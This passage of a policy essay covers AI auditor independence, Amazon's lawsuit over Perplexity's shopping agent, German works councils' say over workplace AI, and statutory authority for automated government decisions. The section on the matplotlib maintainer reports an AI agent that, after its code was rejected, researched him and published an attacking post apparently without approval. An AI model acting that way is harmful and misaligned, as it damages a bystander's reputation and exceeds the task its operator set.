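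The auditor's main task is to report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules specify which subjects the framework must cover and require the company to follow it, but the company sets its own risk thresholds. If it raises one, it has 30 days to publish the change and a justification, and the next auditor will check its conduct against the new threshold. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that stayed within its thresholds only because it had raised them.

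A bad report has modest consequences. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to be audited. The company publishes a redacted copy of the report, and the Act entitles the state only to a redacted copy too. These rules concern catastrophic risk, so they would not help a family that a benefits system wrongly refused. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident of certain kinds.

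California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal mainly with the quality of outside evaluators and auditors. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these bodies may charge the companies they assess market rates, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

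An earlier version of the bill would have let private organizations certify models and withdraw certification, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Certification would have been worth a great deal of money, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. When the legislature dropped the presumption, it removed that incentive, but also the main reason for a developer to seek an assessment.

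The second law, AB 1405, covers audits that companies need to comply with state law, and from 2029 only registered auditors may perform them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone who was materially involved in the audited subject as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. They must also report any important gaps in the access they received, which would help readers spot an audit for which the company provided too little information. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules.

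An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward has a reason to be lenient. California has written rules for auditors, but its existing frontier law, as Morrison Foerster notes, does not require an independent audit. Illinois does require frontier developers to have one.

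### What happens when the audited company pays

Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, but a company can influence its auditor without such a fee. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep the same firm for ten years. A harsh first report puts $18 million of future fees at risk, even though no payment depends on what the report finds.

The best-known evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit to environmental audits but chose and paid their own auditors. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers left a random selection of plants under this system and randomly assigned each of the others an auditor,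 who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest audits can change what companies do as well as what regulators know.

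The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so a legislature can't learn from it how much random assignment alone would achieve. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI risk, because a second technician can measure the same chimney. A second auditor could establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but two honest auditors might disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, with no measurement to settle it.

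Even so, the basic problem carries over, and Illinois has kept the part of the old Gujarat system that caused it. The remedy would require little new administration. Illinois will already charge large developers a share of its agency's administrative costs, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, drawing them from a registry like California's. The harder problem is that few firms understand frontier models well. Random assignment from a list of three would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, especially if all three also hope to sell other services to the same few developers.

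### Which arrangements make an outsider independent?

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any outsider in these arrangements. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer doesn't choose these evaluators and can't lawfully keep them out.

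| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who decides what the outsider sees | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | OpenAI | A public report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer, by contract | Evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The law, with security limits that the developer sets | A redacted public report and possible fines |
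| EU AI Act | The Commission | The law | An order to change, restrict or withdraw the model |

An outsider is independent if they can deliver an unwelcome finding, get it to the people who need it, and still have work and access next year. The Hugging Face investigators delivered such a finding and largely got it to the people who needed it, but they had no assurance of future work or access. Embedded evaluators and California's voluntary assessors are in a similar position. They provide a second opinion, which may be excellent and is much better than none, but a developer can stop asking for it. Illinois has gone further by making the audit compulsory. If it also took the choice of auditor away from the company, auditors would be close to independent on the narrow question of whether the company follows its own rules.

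Only the Commission is both independent of the developer and able to overrule it, but it normally can use that power only late, because a developer does not need its permission to release a model in Europe. By the time the Commission's experts find a serious danger, the model may have been on sale for months.

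## Can a user's consent authorize an AI agent whose actions affect other people?

Once a model is on sale, its users approve most of what it does. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding a product, paying for it and arranging delivery. A user expands the agent's decision authority whenever she lets it take a step without asking her. Her consent authorizes what it does with her own money and data, but the agent also deals with sellers, website owners and strangers who have not consented.

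### What consent changes, and for whom

If a woman lets her neighbor borrow her bicycle, he does not wrong her by riding it away, although this would have been theft before she agreed. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that lawyers call rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* explains. A *claim* is a right against someone who owes the holder a duty, such as the duty not to take her bicycle. A *power* is the ability to change who owes what to whom. By consenting, the woman uses a power over her own claims.

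Philosophers disagree about what consent does. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, describes accounts on which consent removes a duty, and others on which it only prevents the person who consented from complaining later about an act that may remain a serious wrong. Even on accounts where consent removes the duty, it removes only the wrong to the person who consented, so the act may still be wrong in other respects.

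Consent can therefore normally waive only duties owed to the person who gives it. The exceptions are narrow. *The Scope of Consent* notes, for example, that parents can permit someone to touch their own child but not other people's children.

An act can also affect people without infringing any of their claims. Someone who buys the last dishwasher in a shop disappoints the next customer but doesn't need her permission. A user's consent is insufficient only when the agent's act infringes someone else's claim.

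Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, similarly prevents a principal (the person who appoints an agent) from passing on a power she lacks. A homeowner can authorize an estate agent to sell her house but not the house next door. If she misleads buyers about how much authority the agent has, a court may hold her to a deal she never approved, but the agent still can't sell the neighbor's house.

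A principal may still have to pay for harm she had no right to authorize. Employers are generally liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, and other principals are generally liable for wrongs they ordered or later endorsed. A principal can also be liable for her own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. But agency law assumes the agent is a person, so it doesn't apply directly to software. A court may instead treat an AI agent as a tool and ask whether its user was careless with it.

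### One errand, four permissions

Suppose a man who shares an email account with his partner asks an AI agent to buy a used dishwasher. The agent haggles with a private seller and searches the mailbox for the kitchen measurements. It also compares prices on a retail website whose terms bar automated access. After delivery, it posts a review of the seller.

| Act | Whose claims it may infringe | Does the user's permission cover them? |
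|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the purchase | The user's, over his money; the seller's, against deception | It covers his money. The seller can agree to a price for herself, but a lie about a rival offer would still wrong her |
| Reading the shared mailbox | The user's, his partner's and their correspondents', to privacy | It covers only his own privacy |
| Posting a review | The seller's, against damaging falsehoods; the review site's, under its rules | No, though an honest review doesn't need the seller's permission |
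| Using the website | The site owner's, over its servers and under its terms | No |

The negotiation raises the fewest problems because the seller can refuse. The mailbox is harder because the man is free to read everything in it himself. *Third-Party Consent* discusses a similar problem in American search law. When a wife lets the police into a home she owns with her husband, she uses her own property rights and does not waive his. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the Supreme Court held that one occupant's consent is not enough for a search without a warrant if the other is present and objects. The partner in the dishwasher example has had no chance to object. If the agent sends what it reads to a company's servers, her letters go there too, and she did not agree to that by sharing an account with him.

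### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in a lawsuit over whether an agent may use a website against the website owner's wishes. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer and has an optional assistant that can log in to the customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives its next instructions.

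Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant. When that failed, Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

Perplexity holds that the customer's permission is enough. It argued that its own computers never connect to Amazon's and that the assistant acts only at the customer's direction. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes a Perplexity spokesman defending the right of internet users "to choose whatever AI they want". If a customer may place an order herself, it is hard to see why she may not use software to place it. Perplexity also accused Amazon of suing because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

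Amazon answers that the site must also agree. Its customers have accepted conditions of use that bar unauthorized agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that an Amazon spokeswoman compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

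On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorization. The judges found that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only her tool. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

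This was a real victory for Perplexity, but the judges decided only who was using Amazon's computers. They did not hold that a customer can waive Amazon's claims, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves the customers. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If it is the customer who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its terms, and she probably knows less about them than Perplexity does.

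The Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords.

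Amazon's case against Perplexity continues. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that a judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

Amazon seems right that customers can't consent on its behalf. It's less clear how much Amazon is entitled to control. It has a claim over its servers and a good reason to protect account data, but a shopper who ignores advertisements doesn't wrong the shop. Whether a very large store should be free to admit only the agents it likes is a question of competition policy, which neither Amazon nor its customers can settle for everyone else.

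### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Unlike Amazon, most bystanders don't have lawyers and engineers to defend their claims. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation that maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor machine-written code, and that the project required a human who could show that they understood each change. After the rejection, the agent researched him and published an angry 1,100-word post attacking him.

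The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

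Shambaugh could not verify this. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post while pretending to be AI. He had reported earlier, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the post came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. That suggests software was doing the work, but it can't establish who decided on the attack.

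By their own account, the operator removed a human check and so expanded the agent's decision authority. They were entitled to do that with their own accounts and computer, and had even isolated the agent on a separate virtual machine to protect their personal data. But their consent could not authorize putting Shambaugh's reputation at risk, and they had left it unprotected. The damage was not trivial, since about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

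Who made the decision matters more for liability than for consent, since nobody asked Shambaugh either way. In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. An operator who never read the post might argue that they could not have foreseen it, but that argument looks weak if they had told a combative agent to answer critics without asking. Shambaugh would also first have to find out whom to sue. The operator could have revoked the agent's authority at any time, but let it run for six days after the attack and bore little of the harm from doing so.

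### What could protect the people who never agreed?

The most direct remedy is to get permission from whoever holds the claim. A website or software project can publish its rules once for all agents, as matplotlib did, so nobody has to negotiate each visit. Goldman warns that if such rules had too much legal force, people would have to check their permission for every site they visit. Owners are also likely to claim more control than they need.

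Developers can build limits into an agent, such as requiring the user's confirmation before it publishes anything about a named person. This would help with careless users, who rarely change default settings, but less with determined ones. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machine, and its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh adds that large developers' safety measures can't control open models on personal computers.

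He wants rules that make agents identifiable and let others trace them to their operators. In his own case, Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations about the affair that AI had invented and attributed to him. Because readers knew whom to hold responsible, the site admitted the error and its reporter apologized. But identification also has disadvantages for users. A shop that can recognize an agent can block it, and a public register of operators would end much harmless anonymity. A platform could reduce the second problem by keeping the operator's name private unless a court asks for it.

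Identification also makes liability workable. Suppose one agent in a thousand causes $50,000 of harm in a year. To cover the claims, an insurer would have to charge each operator at least $50 a year. If agents that publish without a human check cause harm ten times as often, their operators would have to pay at least $500, which would give them a reason to put the check back. These figures are invented, and insurers have little experience with such agents. Insurance also pays only for harm that someone can prove and value in money, and both are hard to do for a lost reputation.

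All of these remedies face the objection that an agent, like a person, could hardly do anything if it needed permission from everyone it might affect. A driver puts every pedestrian on her route at some risk, and she could never ask them all. The principle that everyone affected should have a say is unworkable if it requires separate consent for each act.

The usual reply is that people already impose risks on each other under shared rules. Legislatures set speed limits, require licenses and make drivers carry insurance. Pedestrians can reasonably accept the risks drivers impose, whether or not passengers consent, because the risk to each pedestrian is small, most of them benefit from the roads, and they can vote for people who will change the rules. Public rules could similarly permit an agent to impose small, ordinary risks without asking anyone, as long as its operator is identifiable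 and insured.

This reply is convincing where such rules exist, but for AI agents they mostly don't yet. Existing rules may also fail once agents act under them, because they depend on people acting slowly. A volunteer can review a few poor code changes a week but not hundreds, even if each sender has done nothing unusual. Each user's permission covers one agent, and no user can approve what all the agents do together.

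The objection about numbers also doesn't excuse an attack on one identifiable man. Legislators could require anyone who lets an agent publish about other people to do what newspapers normally do, which is to have an editor read an article before publication and give its subject someone to complain to afterward. Requiring the subject's permission would be the wrong remedy, since journalists may criticize people without asking them, and a rule against that would mostly protect the powerful.

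## Should workers share the decision to introduce AI systems that judge or direct them?

Unlike the volunteer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, employees have a contract with whoever runs the system. Employers use software to rank job applicants, assign tasks, score performance and pick candidates for dismissal. By default, the employer alone decides whether to introduce such a system, on the grounds that it owns the business and its employees agreed to work under its direction.

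### The employer's claim to decide

Suppose a German warehouse company with 600 employees wants a system that tells workers which goods to collect next, scores their speed and proposes whom to dismiss. The managers have a decent case for deciding this themselves. They pay for the system, know the business and lose money if the work goes badly, and a firm that needed permission for every new tool would be hard to run. Even Stone and Mittelstadt, who are strict about legitimacy, accept that companies can use their ordinary legal power to hire and fire without fresh approval.

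Ownership entitles a company to choose its scanners and servers, but the right to direct people has to come from their agreement. Employment contracts are open-ended because nobody can list every instruction in advance, and this suits both sides. But a woman who joined in 2019 agreed to work for supervisors who could see that she was limping and give her an easier shift, and she couldn't have considered a system that nobody had built yet.

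Coming to work each day is weak evidence that a warehouse worker agrees to let software assign her tasks, because quitting may cost her months of pay and the next warehouse may use the same software. Like the housing claimant, she needs information and a reasonable alternative before her agreement counts for much. She also can't easily negotiate her own terms, because a system that distributes work among 600 people needs one set of rules for all of them.

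These arguments don't entitle employees to approve every new piece of equipment. Employees have a stronger claim when a system judges or directs them, because the company is then changing who exercises power over them and how. Since the same rules have to apply to everyone, it makes sense for employees to negotiate them through representatives.

### How co-determination works in Germany

Co-determination is the legal right of employees' representatives to approve or block certain employer decisions. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives this right to works councils, which the employees of a workplace elect. In 2020, a study commission of the German parliament called for a "refresh" of labor rights to protect employees' influence as AI spread, according to FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*. Parliament then amended the Act to address AI.

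In the warehouse, the works council becomes involved while the system is still being planned. Under section 90, the company must inform the council in good time about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and hand over the documents. It must also consult the council early enough for objections to change the plan, though it doesn't have to accept them.

Warehouse workers seldom know how to examine a scoring model, so section 80 lets the council bring in an expert. On most subjects, the council may do so only as far as its duties require. When the council has to assess AI, the Act treats the expert as necessary, so the company can't argue that the council could manage without one. The council and the company still have to agree on the details.

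The council has more power over personnel rules. Under section 95, the company needs the council's approval for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss, including when AI helps to draft them. In a workplace with more than 500 employees, the council can demand that the company adopt such guidelines. It is less clear how the section applies to a system that has no written guideline and has learned from past dismissals whom to propose for dismissal.

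The council's most important right in practice is in Section 87, which requires the company to get the council's agreement before it introduces or uses any technical device "designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. German courts read "designed" broadly. According to Ius Laboris, a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. The rule plainly covers the scoring system.

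If the company and the council can't agree on the scoring system, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the labor court appoints an independent chair if the two sides can't agree on one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and the members have discussed the matter again. The committee's decision then takes the place of an agreement. The company pays the committee's costs, and either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in the labor court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

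go-with-us' *Datenschutz und Leistungs- und Verhaltenskontrolle* describes a real case similar to the example. A company that stores and delivers goods ordered online wanted to introduce its international group's IT system, which ran on servers in the United States, but couldn't reach an agreement with its works council. A conciliation committee then imposed an agreement that defined what the company could use the system for, allowed checks on performance and behavior only in particular circumstances, and required the company to tell the council about those checks. The council went to court for stronger data protection, but a regional appeal court in Hesse ruled against it in December 2024, holding that a works council can't use co-determination to enforce data protection rules that already bind the employer. The company could use the system within limits, which is a more typical result of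 shared authority than a flat refusal.

### Monitoring needs agreement, but handing over a decision may not

| What the company does | What it owes the works council | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to use AI in its procedures (section 90) | Information, documents and early consultation | The company |
| Introduces a device that can monitor staff (section 87) | Agreement | The conciliation committee |
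| Sets general assessment criteria or selection guidelines (sections 94 and 95) | Approval | The conciliation committee |
| Dismisses an employee (section 102) | Consultation beforehand, without which the dismissal is void | The company, though the employee can sue |
| Restructures in a way that may seriously harm staff (sections 111 and 112) | Negotiation over the change and over compensation | The company on the change, usually the committee on compensation |

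The Act gives the council its strongest right over monitoring, but only a right to be consulted over the use of AI as such. Suppose a company buys two products. One records how fast each employee works and shows the figures to a supervisor, who decides how to respond. The other assigns tasks, overrides the supervisor and keeps no record of individual performance. The company needs the council's agreement to introduce the first product, even though a person still makes every decision. It may only have to consult the council about the second, which takes a decision away from a person.

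This gap is narrower than it looks, because nearly all workplace software keeps records about its users. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an employers' association, treats most AI as subject to compulsory co-determination in practice. Councils therefore usually get to negotiate, but the law focuses the negotiations on which data the company stores and who may see it. A skillful council can offer to accept some monitoring in return for a promise that a supervisor will review every proposed dismissal, but a council with less bargaining power may not get that promise.

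If the benefits office were German, its caseworkers, as public employees, would come under separate staff-representation laws. The federal law contained no rules on AI when Zöllner (2024) compared these laws with the Works Constitution Act in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*. The omission surprised some observers, who called for new legislation.

### What German courts have decided

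The best-known German ruling on AI and works councils concerned ChatGPT. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe a global medical technology manufacturer that let employees use the chatbot at work through private accounts, at their own expense, and published guidelines for this on its intranet. The works council asked the Hamburg labor court for a temporary injunction prohibiting the use of such tools and the publication of the guidelines.

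The court refused on 16 January 2024, finding no right of co-determination under the parts of section 87 on employees' conduct, monitoring and health, as LexBlog sets out. Employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser, so the judges saw no risk of surveillance, according to Bird & Bird. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) notes that the decision covers only an employer that supplies no AI infrastructure of its own and merely sets rules for optional use. A company that builds a chatbot into its own systems can't rely on the decision.

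The ruling seems right on those facts, but a test based on surveillance can miss a shift in authority. Suppose a manager asks her private chatbot which three of her team to let go and follows its answer. The company monitors nobody, yet three people lose their jobs on the recommendation of a system that no one approved for that purpose. The works council would still have to hear the reasons for each dismissal, but the manager might not mention the chatbot. Informal use is probably common. Agitano's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* cites survey data showing that 48.4% of German firms that use AI use free tools, and 22.5% rely on them entirely.

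Albrecht (2026), in *LAG Köln*, reports a more recent ruling by the regional labor court in Cologne. The court held that a conciliation committee set up to deal with a restructuring caused by AI can't also decide on the introduction and use of the AI systems if one side objects. Employees about to lose their jobs to a system can therefore bargain in that committee over the consequences, but they can't force it to decide whether or how the system is used.

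Software can also make it harder to form a works council. Artikel-Presse's *Betriebsratswahlen bei Plattform-Lieferdiensten* describes a food delivery company that has offices in its larger "hub cities", where coordinators approve leave, revise shifts and decide on warnings and dismissals. Its "remote cities" have only riders, with no premises or local manager, and the riders mostly reach a coordinator by email or through a form in the app. Riders in several remote cities elected works councils in 2023, and the company challenged the elections.

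On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labor Court sided with the company. According to the court's press release, quoted by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026), an area can elect its own council only if it is an establishment, or an independent part of one, with an organization of its own. People still made the important decisions at this company, and the riders may be able to take part in a council based at a hub. But the ruling's logic is uncomfortable, because employees may lose their local council when a company replaces its local managers with an app and a distant office.

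### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Companies must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system that monitors or evaluates workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Requiring consultation again after a substantial change is valuable because updates can give a modest system more authority. The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm. Workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports.

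These are rights to be heard and to complain, so the company still makes the final decision on introducing the system. The directive may help workers more through its rules on who counts as an employee. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that authorities must look at how the work is actually done, including the use of automated monitoring and decision-making. If the facts point to direction and control, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The more closely an app directs a courier, the stronger her claim to be an employee, which is the reverse of what happened to the riders in the remote cities. Employee status may in turn bring her under stronger national rules.

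Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that roughly ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of it. In late November Germany had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a different directive, according to Human Rights Watch. Until governments act, many of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers can't count on these protections.

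The EU AI Act won't fill the gap soon because, as Agitano notes, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including AI in personnel management, to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions from biometric signals already applies, with narrow medical and safety exceptions.

### California protects workers after the system arrives

In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. One of them, SB 947, takes effect in July 2027 and forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone by relying *solely* on an automated system. If an employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the result.

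National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the result against her. If the reviewer instead confirms the result, the employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

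California's new law helps an individual who faces dismissal, and unlike the German monitoring rule, it applies to the decision itself. But it gives employees no say in choosing the system or its criteria. The version that Newsom vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and would have required notice before use in most cases, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the new law, an employer can let software direct a worker's whole day without telling her, as long as it doesn't discipline or dismiss her on that basis.

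Much will depend on the word "primarily", because an employer that calls the software's score one factor among several may avoid both the human check and the notice. One in four surveyed managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to cut, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, so this distinction affects many people. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, a company that skipped the check for 200 dismissals would owe $100,000, perhaps less than a year of proper reviews would cost. Courts can order other relief, but the legislature removed a clause in an early draft that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

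The law also allows a union and an employer to explicitly waive its provisions in a collective agreement. This could weaken the protection if the union bargains badly. It could also let employees trade a check on each dismissal for something they value more, such as a right to approve any new system before the employer turns it on. Employees without a union can't make that trade.

### Would a veto protect insiders at everyone else's expense?

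A works council answers to the people who already have jobs. Customers might gain from lower prices and job seekers from fairer hiring, but neither group elects the council. The German Act requires a conciliation committee to consider the interests of the establishment and of the employees concerned, and it mentions no one else. The problem is most serious in hiring. Suppose a new system would help outside applicants by stopping the warehouse from favoring friends of its current staff. The council could refuse to approve the new guidelines.

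Bargaining can solve part of this problem. Suppose a system would save the warehouse €1 million a year but cost its employees €400,000 in lost bonuses and harder work. If the company keeps the whole saving, it can pay the employees €500,000 and everyone gains. But if competition forces it to pass €800,000 on to customers, it keeps only €200,000, which is too little to cover the employees' loss. They would have good reason to refuse the system, even though its total benefits exceed its costs by €600,000. A veto is therefore most likely to do harm when most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

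Leaving the decision to the company creates the opposite risk. If the system saved only €200,000 in total and still cost employees €400,000, a company that kept the saving would have a financial reason to introduce it anyway. (All these figures are invented, and some losses, such as being under constant observation, are hard to express in euros.) A company that decides alone can therefore harm its staff, much as staff with an absolute veto can harm customers and applicants.

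German co-determination handles this better than the word "veto" suggests. A works council can't block a system indefinitely, because the committee can approve it over the council's objections. The council can't call a strike over the dispute either, since the Act forbids industrial action between it and the employer. In a restructuring, it can usually obtain compensation but can't stop the change. The harm to outsiders therefore comes mainly from delay and from any concessions the company makes to avoid it. German unions also have mixed views of AI. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for works councils, calls AI necessary to strengthen Germany's economy but warns of its risks.

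Employers and works councils often have to guess what a system will do. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German union federation, acknowledges that there are few reliable studies of AI's effects on employees, workplaces and the quality of work. This favors agreements that the parties can revisit. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but on matters where a conciliation committee could impose terms, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. This keeps the company from escaping its promises by waiting out the notice period. But a council that regrets its consent also can't have the system switched off just by giving notice, so it should negotiate a trial period at the start. Agreements should cover updates too, and vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from an employers' association,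 already addresses which later changes require a new agreement.

Workers should share the decision when a system will judge or direct them, with a neutral body to settle deadlocks. Their representatives know things about the work that managers miss, they bear the consequences, and workers can vote them out. Neither the employer nor the works council represents applicants and customers, so legislators still have to protect them through discrimination and consumer law that the two sides can't bargain away. Germany would also need to change what triggers its strongest co-determination right. The DGB wants new co-determination rules for AI. A simple one would add systems that assign work or make decisions about staff to the list in section 87, whether or not they monitor anyone.

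## Does a government need a statute before a computer may decide a citizen's case?

A government office's power over claimants comes from legislation, which normally gives each power to a particular official. Suppose the law behind the benefits office allows "the Director" to refuse housing support "if satisfied that the claimant is not in need". The Director can't read every file, so the law lets her delegate this power to her officers. Software isn't an officer, and it may not be capable of being "satisfied" of anything. If she switches on automatic refusals, a family evicted after being refused support could argue in court that nobody with the power to refuse them had made the decision.

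### The rule in Australia

In Australia, a system that makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. This is the current rule in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a guide for officials who want the Office to draft a bill. The rule doesn't cover software that summarizes a file or recommends an answer, because an official still makes the decision.

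The bill should also make someone answerable for the result by naming a person by position, such as the minister or the head of the agency. It usually treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. This is a legal fiction, because the minister may never see the case, but it gives the claimant someone to challenge. It also fits the Australian Constitution, which lets the High Court review what an "officer of the Commonwealth" does, because a computer is not an officer.

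The Office is more cautious about decisions that call for judgment. A computer can check whether a claimant is over 18, but whether she made "reasonable efforts" depends on her circumstances. Software may apply fixed criteria to a case that an official should have considered on its merits. Agencies should therefore consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause that covers such decisions. Senate committees also generally expect the Act itself to identify which decisions a computer may make, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) noted in an earlier edition. However, the guidance is not official policy, and Parliament can pass a clause that departs from it.

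### A letter that was not a decision

A statute can protect claimants as well as restrain officials. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a man a letter offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, including interest. He paid on time. The tax office then demanded more interest and explained that nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered the details into a computer template and sent the letter without checking the wording.

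Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it, and that here nobody had reached the conclusion that was expressed. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the law had to adapt as agencies increasingly produce outcomes without any human reasoning about the case.

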